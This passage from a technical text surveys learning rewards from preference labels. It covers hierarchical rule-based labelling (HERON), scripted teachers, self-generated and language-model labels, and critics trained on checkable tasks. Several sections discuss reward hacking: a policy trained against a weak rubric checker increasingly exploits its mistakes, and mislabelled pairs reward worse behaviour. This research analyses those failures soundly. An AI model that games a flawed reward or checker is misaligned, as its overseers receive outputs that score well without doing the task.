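A designer can avoid choosing λ by never adding the two rewards. A program compares two segments using the hand-written terms and records which is better. A reward model learns from these labels, and the agent trains on the reward model alone, so the written terms affect the policy only through the labels. Labeling this way takes very little time or compute, so the program can produce as many labels as the reward model needs.

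### HERON: a ranked list instead of weights

The fullest version of this idea is HERON, which Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*. The designer lists the measurements that matter, called signals, in order of importance, and sets no weights. Let $z_l(\sigma)$ be the total of the $l$-th signal over segment σ, with signs arranged so that more is better. To label a pair, the program works down the list:

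1. It compares the two segments' totals on the first signal.
2. If they differ by more than a margin $\delta_1$, the segment with the higher total gets the label and the comparison ends.
3. If not, the pair counts as tied on that signal, and the program moves to the next signal, which has its own margin.
4. If the pair ties on every signal, the program discards it.

Each margin is the signal's standard deviation over the collected segments. Suppose a traffic controller's list starts with queue length (margin 5 cars) and then waiting time (margin 60 seconds). One segment has 12 cars queuing and 300 seconds of waiting, and another has 14 cars and 420 seconds. The queue lengths differ by less than their margin, so they count as a tie, and the first segment is preferred because its waiting time is shorter by more than 60 seconds.

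A neural network then learns a reward from these labels with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. When training starts from random behaviour, the program has to keep labelling segments from newer policies, because a reward model fitted to random behaviour scores skilled behaviour inaccurately.

### Traffic lights, programs and robots

In the traffic experiment, four agents controlled the lights of a simulated two-by-two road grid. An earlier version of the paper, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2024), gives the written reward used to grade every policy:

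$$R = -0.5\,(\text{queue} + \text{wait} + \text{delay}) - 0.25\,\text{emergency stops} - \text{light changes} + \text{cars passed}$$

The baselines were agents trained on this formula, agents trained on weighted sums whose weights decreased down the same ranked list, and combinations of policies each trained on one signal. HERON scored higher on the formula than all of them (p < 0.005), so the agents trained directly on the formula must not have found its best policy. They trained for only three episodes of 3,000 steps, and the learned reward was probably easier to learn from in that time.

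Results became unstable when waiting time was low on the list, because the policy could leave a few cars waiting for a long time. An automatic search over weights also found good policies, but it took 5 to 15 times as many tuning runs.

For code generation, the list consisted of the share of unit tests passed, the type of error, and similarity to an expert's solution. The main baseline was CodeRL's reward, which is −1.0 if a program fails to compile, −0.6 if it crashes, −0.3 if it fails a test and +1.0 if it passes every test. Bukharin and colleagues trained a small language model on each reward and had it write 200 programs for each of 5,000 problems. With one attempt per problem, the success rates were 1.72% for HERON and 1.71% for CodeRL. With 50 attempts, they were 10.19% and 9.81%. On a set of more basic problems, the success rates with one attempt were 7.40% for HERON and 6.58% for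 CodeRL.

These gains are small and may not come entirely from the labels. In this experiment, the researchers multiplied the learned reward by $\alpha^F$, where $F$ is 3 for a program that passes every test, 2 for one that fails a test and 1 for one that produces an error. They tried α = 1, 2 and 3. With α = 3, the multipliers are 27, 9 and 3, so the reward used to train the policy includes a hand-written factor.

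The robot tasks had no obvious ranking of signals, which makes them a harder test. The scores below are normalised returns under the benchmark's own reward:

| Reward used in training | Ant | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own reward | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Weighted sum of signals | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| HERON | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

HERON clearly beat the weighted sum on Ant. On Half-Cheetah, where the only signals were progress and power use, the two methods performed about the same, and both fell far short of the benchmark's reward.

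Bukharin and colleagues also ranked five types of human ratings of language-model answers by importance, with correctness first. The resulting model beat its starting model in 65% of comparisons, against 57% for the better of two weighted-sum baselines. However, the HERON model and the baselines used different training algorithms, so the ranking may not explain the whole difference.

A program can also rank behaviour by progress through a task. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, describe each task as a finite automaton, a diagram of stages in which completing the right subtask moves the agent to the next stage. To make an iron sword in a small Minecraft-like world, for example, the agent must collect wood, stone and iron in that order. A trajectory's score is

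$$w_s \times \text{subtasks completed in order} \;-\; w_d \times \text{distance to the next one}$$

with $w_s$ much larger than $w_d$, so that distance mostly breaks ties. The program uses the score only to decide which trajectory is better. The baselines included a hand-written reward of +3 for each subtask in order, −1 for one out of order, +9 for finishing and −0.1 per step. On two larger tasks, one of them a simulated warehouse robot, agents trained from labels learned more efficiently than every baseline. In four grid worlds, the version that kept labelling new trajectories was the most efficient in two and competitive in the others.

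### What a label keeps and what it loses

A label records only which of two segments ranks higher, so it doesn't depend on the units. If a designer records waiting time in minutes instead of seconds, the segments' totals and the margin between them shrink by a factor of 60, but every label stays the same. In a weighted sum, the same change would make waiting time count for a sixtieth as much.

Bukharin and colleagues tested whether this helps when conditions change during training. Halfway through the traffic runs, they changed the speed limit from 35 miles per hour to 25, 30, 40 or 45. Agents trained on a weighted sum were sensitive to the change at their usual learning rate. With a learning rate 100 times smaller they were steadier, but they learned slowly and ended with a lower reward. HERON reached a high reward at all four new limits. The researchers argue that faster or slower traffic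 changes the size of the signals, which changes both the overall scale of a weighted sum and the balance between its terms. A sum that kept re-estimating its normalisation during training might have performed better.

The label also omits the size of the difference. A queue that is six cars longer produces the same label as one that is sixty cars longer, and a scratched parcel produces the same label as a robot falling down the stairs. This matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route past a staircase, where it delivers promptly 99% of the time and falls 1% of the time, or a long route that always makes it late. The labels rank a prompt delivery above a late one, and a late one above a fall. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit these labels perfectly and give the short route an expected reward of 1.98, compared with 1 for the long route. Rewards of 2, 1 and −1,000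 fit them just as well, but give the short route an expected reward of about −8, which makes the long route better.

Comparisons can show how much one term matters relative to another if the labeler makes trade-offs. If someone prefers a clip with one collision and five extra metres of progress to a clip with neither, then avoiding a collision matters less to them than five metres of progress. A ranked list with collisions at the top never produces such a label, because no amount of progress makes up for a difference in collisions above the margin.

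A teacher's errors can also show how much better one option is than another. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, model a teacher who picks the better of two options with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$, where Δ is the true gap in value and β measures how reliable the teacher is. A learner that knows β can work out the gap from the error rate. A perfectly reliable teacher always picks the better option, whatever the gap, so its choices reveal only the order. A program that always applies the same rule has the same limitation. The designer could add errors at the rate implied by the hand-written reward totals, but the fitted reward would then reproduce the hand-written one, including its weights.

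### Labels that go in a circle

HERON's margins can make the labels contradict each other. Take two signals, both better when higher, with a margin of 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second, and three segments:

$$A = (0,\ 3), \qquad B = (0.8,\ 2), \qquad C = (1.6,\ 1)$$

- A and B differ by 0.8 on the first signal, which counts as a tie. A wins on the second, by 3 to 2.
- B and C also differ by 0.8 on the first signal. B wins on the second, by 2 to 1.
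- C and A differ by 1.6 on the first signal, so C wins there and the program never looks at the second.

No reward function can match all three labels, because it would need $R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A)$. Using a larger network or collecting more labels doesn't remove this contradiction.

The fitted reward then depends on how often each pair appears. If all three are equally common, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when A, B and C have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the labels. If the pair of A and C is ten times rarer than the other two, the loss is lowest with A about 2.2 above B and B about 2.2 above C, which gives the highest reward to A, the segment that does worst on the most important signal. If that pair is ten times more common instead, the order reverses and C has the highest reward. An agent could also move from C to B to A, getting the better label at each step,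 while the most important signal fell from 1.6 to 0.

Setting the margins to zero removes the cycle, but then tiny differences on the first signal decide almost every pair, and the later signals hardly affect the labels. Rounding the first signal into bands also removes the cycle. With bands of width 1, A and B share the lowest band and C is in the next, so the order is C, A, B. But two nearly identical segments on either side of a boundary count as different.

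Some rules, such as the one in *VeruSteer* (2026), don't need margins. *VeruSteer* trains a program to choose what to fix next in code that a proof checker has rejected. Its rule ranks repair attempts that end in a verified program above those that don't, then ranks successes by speed and failures by progress. This ranking can't produce a cycle of preferences, and neither can the single score that Alinejad and colleagues use. They prove that their method finds a nearly optimal policy under assumptions that include consistent labels and fitted returns that are numerically close to the true ones. Labels that record only order cannot guarantee that the returns will be close.

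### Pooling written labels with better ones

A designer with only a few human labels might add thousands generated by a hand-written reward term. This works well on pairs that the term ranks correctly. On pairs where the term and the human labelers disagree, the learned preference depends on how many labels come from each source.

Take one such contested pair, and let $q$ be the share of its labels that are wrong. As before, the loss is lowest when the predicted chance of each choice matches its share of the labels. The fitted reward of the worse segment minus that of the better one is therefore

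$$\Delta = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If the rule supplies 300 incorrect labels and people supply 200 correct ones, then $q$ = 0.6 and the fitted reward favours the worse segment by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. An agent trained on this reward has an incentive to choose the worse behaviour, which can lead to reward hacking.

Adding more labels in the same proportions doesn't help, because it multiplies the whole loss by a constant and leaves the minimum in the same wrong place. It only reduces the random variation around that minimum, from about 0.09 with 500 labels to about 0.009 with 50,000.

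To reverse the preference, the designer must lower $q$ below one half or give human labels more weight. In this example, each human label would need to count for more than 1.5 written ones. With 10,000 written labels and 100 human ones, each human label would need to count for more than 100 written ones, and mistaken human labels would carry the same weight. The arithmetic is the same if labels from an AI model replace the written ones.

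Barnett and colleagues show that a learner can safely combine teachers of different reliability, and that querying a less reliable teacher is sometimes more informative. But they assume that the learner knows each teacher's β and that every teacher picks the better option more than half the time on every pair. A hand-written rule that always gets one kind of pair wrong violates the second assumption, however accurate it is on other pairs.

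### Scripted teachers

Most experiments on preference learning also get their labels from a written reward, but they do so to test an algorithm quickly without paying people. A scripted teacher, like the one in the PEBBLE test, produces the labels using the benchmark's own formula as the hidden reward. Researchers treat this formula as the true objective and also use it to score the trained agent, whereas HERON's list is a designer's best attempt to describe what matters.

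Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, turned this into a benchmark with six simulated teachers:

- The *oracle* always picks the segment with the higher total.
- The *stochastic* teacher chooses at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities.
- The *mistake* teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- The *skip* teacher refuses to judge when both totals are low.
- The *equal* teacher calls a tie when the totals are close.
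- The *myopic* teacher gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one, so a step ten before the end counts for only 35% as much as the last.

They tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently from the oracle, skip and equal teachers, but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers, whose labels can be wrong. On the harder walking task, a four-legged robot learned better from teachers who skipped pairs or called ties than from the oracle. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the five imperfect teachers to users who rate one segment at a time.

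Random errors are a fairly mild test. If a teacher flips 30% of labels at random, $q$ is 0.3 on every kind of pair, and with enough labels the majority will still be right on each kind. If the same number of errors fall on a few kinds of pair, $q$ can exceed one half there. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* compared the two cases using an algorithm built to filter out wrong labels. On a simulated running robot, the average return was 473 with 30% random errors and 182 when the errors fell on the pairs that the reward model was least able to separate. On a walking robot, the return was lower with random errors (363) than with errors on those close pairs (498). Errors on close pairs may do little harm if the two segments really are about equally good. Each average covers only five runs, and returns varied widely between them.

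Scripted labels can show how many comparisons an algorithm needs when the labels all follow one consistent reward, and how quickly it gets worse as a known type of error becomes more common, but they can't show that people judge behaviour by such a reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that labels based on a segment's total reward do not match human judgments. Suppose the reward is minus the distance to a goal. A robot that starts 1 metre away and drifts to 2 and then 3 metres has a total of −6. A robot that starts 9 metres away and heads straight for the goal, through 8 and 7 metres, has a total of −24. The scripted teacher picks the first, but many people would pick the second because it is making better decisions. The paper therefore labels whole trajectories by regret, which measures how much worse the agent's choices were than the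 best ones available. However, a label on a whole trajectory gives less information about which step was good.

Even when researchers collect human labels, they usually grade the agent with the benchmark's reward. A lower score could therefore mean that the labelers were careless or that they wanted something other than what the reward measures.

The choice of data can also hide the difference between scripted and human labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained policies from fixed recordings of a simulated walker. On recordings that included expert walking, the method scored 108 with scripted labels and 91 with human ones. The underlying training algorithm scored 110 with the true reward and 101 with every reward set to zero, so a high score on these recordings is weak evidence that the policy learned from the labels.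 Recordings from a half-trained walker are a better test, because the algorithm scored 73 with the true reward and only 19 with zero rewards. On these recordings, the method scored 66 with scripted labels and 59 with human ones, so most of the benefit remained with human labels.

The hand-written reward can influence preference labels even when real people provide them. In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers labelled 400 pairs of clips of a robot opening a window. The screen displayed each clip's total reward above it as a "soft reference". A volunteer who was unsure could follow the number, so the experiment doesn't separate human judgment from a scripted teacher's labels.

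## Preference labels made by models and by the learner itself

HERON labels pairs with a rule that a designer wrote. A neural network can also label them, without a person judging the pairs or writing down how to judge them. In some systems, the reward model labels new pairs using its own predictions. Others use a separate language model or vision-language model. *Motif*, for example, used Llama 2 to rank game messages.

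A reward model's predictions add no new evidence about what people want, because the model learned about their preferences only from earlier labels. A language model's labels can add new information because it was trained on a large amount of text, including text about doors, hammers and good writing, but they can also introduce the language model's own mistakes.

### Confident predictions as labels

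Labels cost money, but an agent's stored experience contains an almost unlimited supply of unlabelled pairs. In *SURF*, Park and colleagues add these pairs to PEBBLE's training. Each update of the reward model has five steps:

1. The program draws a batch of pairs with real labels and a batch of unlabelled pairs four times as large.
2. The reward model predicts the winner of each unlabelled pair with the Bradley–Terry formula.
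3. If the predicted chance is above a threshold (0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task), the program treats the prediction as a label. Otherwise it skips the pair.
4. The program cuts a shorter stretch at random from each segment, of the same length for both, and keeps the label.
5. It adjusts the reward model to fit both batches, giving the two losses equal weight.

These thresholds are strict, and a label that agrees with a 99% prediction hardly changes the model, because the slope of the loss is only 0.01. Cutting the clips in step 4 can make the label more useful, since the model may be much less certain about the shortened clips than the full ones.

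A simulated robot arm trained with *SURF* on 400 labels learned to open a window as well as one trained on the task's written reward. PEBBLE needed 2,500 labels to reach that level. On a simulated walker, the self-generated labels and the cutting each helped on their own, and *SURF*'s advantage over PEBBLE was largest with only 50 or 100 real labels. Performance dropped when Park and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.95. It also dropped slightly when they made the unlabelled batch seven times as large as the labelled one, probably because the reward model overfitted to its own labels. The real labels came from a scripted teacher that made no mistakes.

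### How self-labelling amplifies errors

Suppose people would prefer clip A to clip B, but the reward model gives B a 60% chance of being preferred. If the program has no confidence threshold, it labels B as preferred. The slope of the loss is then 0.4, and a gradient step of size 1 on the reward gap between the clips raises B's chance to 69%. Two more rounds raise it to 75% and then 80%, without anyone having looked at either clip.

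If the program recorded the model's actual prediction of 60% as the label, the slope would be zero and the model would not change. It changes only because the program rounds 60% up to 100%. This rounding makes the model more confident in its prediction, whether the prediction is right or wrong.

These errors also tend to repeat. A reward model that wrongly favours fast arm movements will mislabel many pairs in the same way. As with a hand-written rule, correct human labels on such pairs then have to outweigh the stored mistakes. *SURF* is less prone to this because it recomputes its own labels at every update, so those labels change once real labels have changed the model's predictions.

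A confidence threshold helps only if the model is more often right when it is more confident. In a Bradley–Terry model, confidence is the size of the gap between two clips' total rewards, which depends partly on clip length. With a gap of 0.1 per step, the predicted chance that the higher-reward clip is preferred is 92% for 25-step clips and 99.3% for 50-step clips. Only the longer pair passes a threshold of 0.99, even though the evidence about each step is no better. Training on confident labels also widens the gaps, so more pairs pass the threshold as training goes on.

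### Comparing the best answer with the worst

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) try to avoid labelling mistakes by choosing pairs that are easier to judge. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, usually 64, and a preference model trained on existing labels picks the best and worst through a tournament. These two answers become a new labelled pair. The researchers then train a new reward model on equal numbers of original and self-generated labels.

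They prove a guarantee for this procedure. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest difference, over all pairs, between the preference model's predicted chance and the true chance that people prefer the first answer. As N grows, the chance that the chosen pair has the right label approaches a value of at least

$$1 - 2\epsilon$$

One $\epsilon$ allows for the model overrating the pair it chose, and the other for it underrating a pair on which everyone would agree. At least 90% of the labels are right if $\epsilon$ is 0.05, but the guarantee falls to 50%, the same as a coin flip, if $\epsilon$ is 0.25. The condition is also hard to meet, since a single badly misjudged kind of answer makes $\epsilon$ large. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers can select the one the model overrates most. Pace and colleagues discuss this risk, but saw no sign of it with up to 64 answers.

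West-of-N trained its preference model on half of the human labels in each dataset, to compare the model's labels with the other half. Doubling the human labels typically makes a reward model about 1% more accurate, while adding West-of-N labels improved accuracy by up to 2.3%. The gains were smaller where the original preference model was less accurate.

With N = 2, the preference model labels whichever two answers the language model writes. This is plain self-labelling, and it made the new reward model worse. The successful runs used the same kind of model and labels, so this result is good evidence that careful selection of pairs matters.

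Some of the benefit probably comes from the answers rather than the labels. Most of the answers in the human datasets came from other models, while West-of-N uses answers from the model that will train on the reward. Pace and colleagues also repeated the procedure, using each new reward model to label pairs for the next. The improvement in accuracy on human labels shrank, but the reward models became better at picking the best of 64 answers. Other models judged those answers, so it's less clear that people would have agreed.

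### Asking a language model to compare robot movements

An outside labeler may find the agent's early behaviour just as hard to judge. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini pairs of clips from simulated robot-arm tasks, written out as lists of positions, and asked which clip in each pair was better. In one pair from a button-pressing task, the arm drifted upwards in one clip and moved back and to the left in the other. Neither movement came close to pressing the button, and it isn't obvious which was better.

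In the RL-SaLLM-F experiments, when GPT-4o mini replaced PEBBLE's scripted teacher, its labels agreed with the teacher's only 58.2% of the time and the robot learned poorly. The RL-SaLLM-F method adds two steps to improve the labels.

The first is a double check, in which the program queries the model about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and discards the pair if the answers disagree. This catches a model that always prefers whichever clip comes first, and it raised agreement with the scripted teacher to 64.8%. Tu and colleagues also tried counting inconsistent answers as ties, but discarding them worked better.

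The check can't catch a mistake that the model makes in both orders. With the full method on the button task, the program discarded 37% of pairs, and 28% of the remaining labels still disagreed with the scripted teacher. GPT-4o mini therefore disagreed with the teacher in both orders on about 18% of all pairs. Some of these answers may be reasonable, because the teacher picks a winner even when the two totals are almost equal.

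The second addition is an imagined trajectory. The program gives the better clip to GPT-4o mini and prompts it to write a list of positions that starts in the same place but gets closer to the goal. After checking the list's length and format, the program stores a label ranking the imagined clip above the real one. The imagined movement doesn't have to be physically possible, because the reward model scores each state separately. It can learn that a gripper at the button is better than one far away, even if no robot could move between the two so quickly.

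Across eight tasks, agents trained with RL-SaLLM-F did about as well as PEBBLE with the scripted teacher, and sometimes better, although they learned more slowly on some tasks. Agents trained without imagined trajectories had low success rates. Agents trained only on imagined trajectories improved quickly at first but often became unstable later. In those runs, every label ranked an imagined clip above a real one, so none compared two real clips. With both kinds of label, agreement with the scripted teacher reached 65% to 72% on the four tasks Tu and colleagues analysed. The larger GPT-4o did better but cost about twenty times as much.

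### Choosing reward code by the labels it predicts

RL-SaLLM-F trains the agent on a learned reward alone. In *CoRe*, Ni and colleagues also use a model's labels to choose a coded reward, which they add to a learned one.

Eureka trains a policy on each version of the reward code that its language model writes, and keeps the version whose policy completes the task most often. Ni and colleagues point out that this could go wrong when a robot has to hammer in a nail. Suppose the code has one term for using the hammer properly and another for the nail's position. Giving the nail term almost all the weight may produce the highest completion rate, but it can also teach the robot to strike with the handle. They report this behaviour in agents that were trained on a simple reward of 1 for success and completed the task in about 61% of trials.

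Some methods keep the version of the reward code that predicts the most preference labels correctly. For example, a robot might drive a nail in by 3 cm with the handle of a hammer in one clip, and by 2 cm with the head in another. Code that gives 1 point per centimetre and a bonus of 0.2 for using the hammer properly scores the clips 3 and 2.2. Raising the bonus to 2 changes the scores to 3 and 4. If the label marks the second clip as better, only the version with the larger bonus predicts it correctly. The program can run this test on stored clips, without training a new policy for each version.

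The labels come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a vision-language model from Google. On the rigid-object tasks, it receives three frames from each clip along with pictures of the start and the finished task, and it picks the better clip or declines to choose. Its instructions are to prefer the clip whose last frame is closer to the finished task, and they don't mention handles. In the hammer example above, it could easily choose the clip that uses the handle, because the nail went in further. Ni and colleagues also choose the first version of the code by task completion before they switch to labels. Switching to labels therefore reduces the reliance on completion less than the hammer example suggests.

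The second reward is a neural network that scores images. It learns from the same labels and from Gemini's estimate of how far the task has progressed in each frame. In one pair from a sweeping task, the estimates were 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 for the winning clip and 0.3 throughout for the other. An extra loss term pushes the network to spread its reward over the frames in a similar pattern. This addresses a weakness of ordinary comparisons, which don't identify the moment that made a clip better. Ni and colleagues call the output a residual reward, but they fit the network to the labels by itself, whereas residual reward models fit the sum of the written and learned rewards.

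During training, GPT-4.1 mini writes new versions of the code at intervals while Gemini labels new clips. The program limits both rewards to between −0.5 and 0.5, so neither can dominate simply because of its units, and then adds them. It recomputes the rewards of stored experience after each update.

#### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Ni and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated tasks. Seven involve rigid objects, and the table gives their success rates in percent. For the cloth, rope and water tasks, it gives returns, where higher is better.

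| Task | Code only | Video-trained reward only | Both | Benchmark's detailed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick a ball into a goal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 93.3 | 94.0 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| Open a drawer | 100 | 88.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Press a button | 59.3 | 8.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Turn a dial | 89.0 | 36.0 | 98.0 | 100 |
| Hammer a nail | 54.0 | 49.3 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| Insert a peg | 88.0 | 36.0 | 100 | 100 |
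| Fold a cloth | −0.32 | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Straighten a rope | 18.6 | 19.0 | 20.6 | 18.1 |
| Move a glass of water | −35.8 | −33.2 | −30.0 | −18.3 |

On the seven rigid-object tasks, the combined reward averaged 99.0% success, against 99.3% for the benchmark's detailed reward and 75.5% for Eureka. The reward code alone averaged 83%, better than Eureka even though the language model hadn't seen the simulator's code. Choosing versions of the code by preference labels therefore seems to work at least as well as choosing them by task completion. Each result is an average of only three runs.

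The code did better than the video-trained reward on most rigid-object tasks but worse on cloth, rope and water, whose changing shapes are hard to describe in a short formula. On the button task, the two rewards reached 59.3% and 8.7% when used separately and 100% when combined. Ni and colleagues suggest that the code helps the robot produce clips worth comparing, while the network adds details that the code leaves out.

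Gemini chose the clip with more progress in 51.5% of pairs, chose the other in 15.0% and gave no preference in 33.5%, so it was right about 77% of the time when it made a choice. The progress estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.48 with actual progress, but using them to guide the reward model still helped. Without them, success on hammering fell from 49.3% to 12.7%.

Better models alone did not match the combined method. On hammering, using GPT-5.4 to write the code raised success only from 54.0% to 54.7%, at nine times the cost. A newer Gemini model raised the video-trained reward's success from 49.3% to 62.6%, at six times the cost. The combined method still depended on the quality of the labeler. It reached 88.7% on hammering with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, but Video-LLaVA-7B, another open model, produced labels too unreliable to use. When Ni and colleagues added a red cube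 that moved around at random, success fell from 98% to 96% on hammering and from 97.3% to 91.7% on sweeping.

They also trained policies in simulations of five real set-ups and ran them on a robot arm without further training, for twenty trials per task. Results for the best alternative method on each task are in parentheses. The robot opened the drawer in 90% of trials (80%), turned the dial in 70% (45%) and hammered in the nail in 80% (35%). It folded a cloth with an average error of 3.2 cm (4.5 cm) and pulled a rope to 84% of its full length (73%).

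The results are strong for task completion, which is also what the labelling instructions describe. They provide little evidence about whether the labels can teach preferences that a success rate doesn't measure, such as which end of the hammer to use.

### Dropping the written formulas

*CoRe* still relies on reward code, but *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues) supports removing it altogether. It trains a simulated four-legged robot to walk at a commanded speed over flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles, using only labels from GPT-5-mini.

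The language model compares each pair of clips separately on how well the robot follows the commanded speed, how stable it is and how smoothly it moves. The program queries the model several times on each criterion and takes the majority answer. A network with one output per criterion learns from these answers, and a state's score is a weighted sum of the three outputs.

*MAPL* got better labels by asking about each criterion separately. These labels agreed with the matching part of an expert's written reward in 88% of pairs for speed, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness. When a single question covered all the criteria, the overall ranking agreed with the full expert reward in 63% of pairs.

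If $g(s)$ is the weighted score of a state, the robot's reward is the change in score, $r_t = g(s_t) - g(s_{t-1})$. This looks like potential-based shaping but lacks the discount factor on the new score. For an episode that never ends, the return is

$$-g(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1}\gamma^{t-1} g(s_t)$$

The scores therefore don't cancel, and the robot still gains by staying in good states. Adding a constant to every score has no effect, so the learned reward's arbitrary constant doesn't matter. If the robot falls and the episode ends, the return is the same as if it had stayed in its last state forever, so it can't escape a bad score by falling early. Replacing the change in score with the score itself made *MAPL* substantially worse on all four terrains.

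The resulting policies followed the commanded speed as well as or better than policies trained on the expert's ten-term reward. *LAPP* failed to produce useful policies without its written reward.

All three criteria mattered. A policy trained on speed alone barely learned to move, and the full combination scored almost twice as high as the best pair of criteria. The tests took place only in simulation, and the main measure was the expert's own formula for speed tracking.

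Chen and colleagues claim that this eliminates task-specific reward engineering. The designer no longer writes reward equations, but still makes three kinds of choice:

- **The criteria.** The designer decides that speed, stability and smoothness are what matter. Energy use and noise aren't on the list, so the labels don't ask about them.
- **The wording.** The instruction for stability asks for a nearly constant body height, little vertical movement and low rolling and pitching speeds. The expert's reward has explicit penalties for the last two. The instruction for smoothness puts stumbling ahead of small differences in control signals, much like a short HERON list written in plain English.
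- **The weights.** Speed, stability and smoothness have weights of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1 on flat ground and hills. On stairs and obstacles, the designer raises the weight on smoothness to 0.25 to discourage stumbling.

The last choice is a small task-specific adjustment. In tests with other weights, the exact values for speed and stability made little difference to the final result, but a high weight on smoothness lowered it. The designer therefore has much less to tune than with ten formulas and their coefficients, but still has to know roughly which criteria should matter most.

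### What can anchor the labels

Someone who uses self-generated labels needs a way to correct them that doesn't depend on the same model's judgment, such as a sample of human labels. Pace and colleagues keep human and self-generated labels in equal numbers, even when they repeat the procedure.

Human labels can also be used to test a labeler. If people check 200 randomly chosen labels and agree with 75%, the true rate is probably within about six points of that. This is enough to distinguish a labeler like GPT-4o mini at 58% from one at 72%. But a kind of behaviour found in 2% of pairs would appear only about four times in the sample, so the test could easily miss a consistent error there. PrefVLM, one of the methods that Ni and colleagues compared with *CoRe*, sends people the labels that look wrong and trains the labeler on their corrections. This uses people's time efficiently, but they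 may never see mistakes that the labeler made with high confidence.

Hand-written reward terms can also limit the effect of labelling errors. The reward code in *CoRe* uses measured positions and distances, so a misleading shadow in a video can't directly change its output. But *CoRe* also uses Gemini's labels to choose which version of the code to keep, so a consistent labelling error can affect both the written and the learned reward.

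A written rule works better than a model's judgement when the designer can state exactly what the agent must avoid. *RLVP* (2026) compared such a rule with a critic, which was the same language model judging its own behaviour. In tests where every attempt at the task failed, training with the rule worked in every run, while training with the critic had no effect. The critic caught every violation that the rule caught, but also flagged about 6% of acceptable behaviour. When violations are rare, most of the flags can be false alarms. If 2% of actions break the rule, about six of every eight flags are wrong. *RLVP* found the critic useful for detecting problems afterwards, but not as a training reward.

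For qualities such as good writing, there may be no rule to write. Moonshot AI dealt with this by using checkable tasks when it trained Kimi K2, a language model it released in 2025. K2 first learned to judge answers from collections of preference labels. It then acted as its own critic during reinforcement learning:

1. K2 writes several answers to an open-ended prompt, such as a request for a story.
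2. Acting as critic, it compares the answers in pairs using written criteria, which include clarity and a ban on opening with praise for the user. The resulting ranking provides the reward.
3. K2 also works on mathematics, logic and coding problems, where a program can check the result.
4. The results on these checkable problems continually update the critic.

The updates use answers from the current version of K2, so the critic keeps learning as the model's answers change. Moonshot AI reasons that a critic which gets better at recognising correct solutions will also judge open-ended answers more accurately. This is plausible for skills that both kinds of task share, such as noticing a contradiction, but less so for taste, because the critic can't learn from mathematics problems whether a story is moving. Checkable problems also can't correct a flaw in the criteria. K2's criteria discourage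 hedging, so the critic may favour answers that sound confident even when the right answer is uncertain.

Some systems from 2026 use self-judgment without this kind of updating. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model to compare answers. It introduces the criteria one at a time, with half the weight on the newest and the rest spread over the earlier ones. Freezing the judge stops it from drifting with the model it trains, but also prevents it from learning from new kinds of answer. In *RLVP*, a frozen critic failed in the same way as one that changed during training, so the failure there came from the critic's false alarms rather than its changing standards.

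*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) updates its critic with scores from another model. This judge model receives the first answer, the critique and the revised answer, and assesses whether the critique identified a real weakness and led to an improvement. The critic is therefore trained on the effect of its advice, but it can still learn any bias in the judge.

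*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the effect of using a weak model to check answers against written criteria. The training reward kept rising, while scores from a separate panel of judges levelled off and the trained model increasingly exploited the checker's mistakes. The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The paper also proposes a warning signal based on the probabilities that the trained model assigns to its own text. The signal tracked the panel's scores but can be computed without them, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

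## How errors in a hand-written supervisor reach the trained policy

A hand-written rule can contribute one term to a total reward. It can also act as a supervisor that determines which of two behaviours is labelled as preferred, or which answers count as correct. The damage from a mistake in the rule depends on the rule's role and on whether training finds the behaviour that the mistake rewards.

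### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return under the written reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the true objective. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

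so that switching from π to π′ improves the written return and worsens the true one.

Almost every pair of rewards meets this condition. If the agent may use any policy, including ones that act at random, the only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one reward gives every policy the same return. One of the paper's examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the written reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, no fixed choice of rooms scores higher than another on the written reward but lower on the true one. A robot that can act at random, however, could clean only the attic half the time and nothing the other half, earning an average of 0.5 written points and 0.5 true points. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 written points and 1 true point, so switching from that to the random policy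 raises the written return and lowers the true one.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, since "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Training may never come near the harmful policy.

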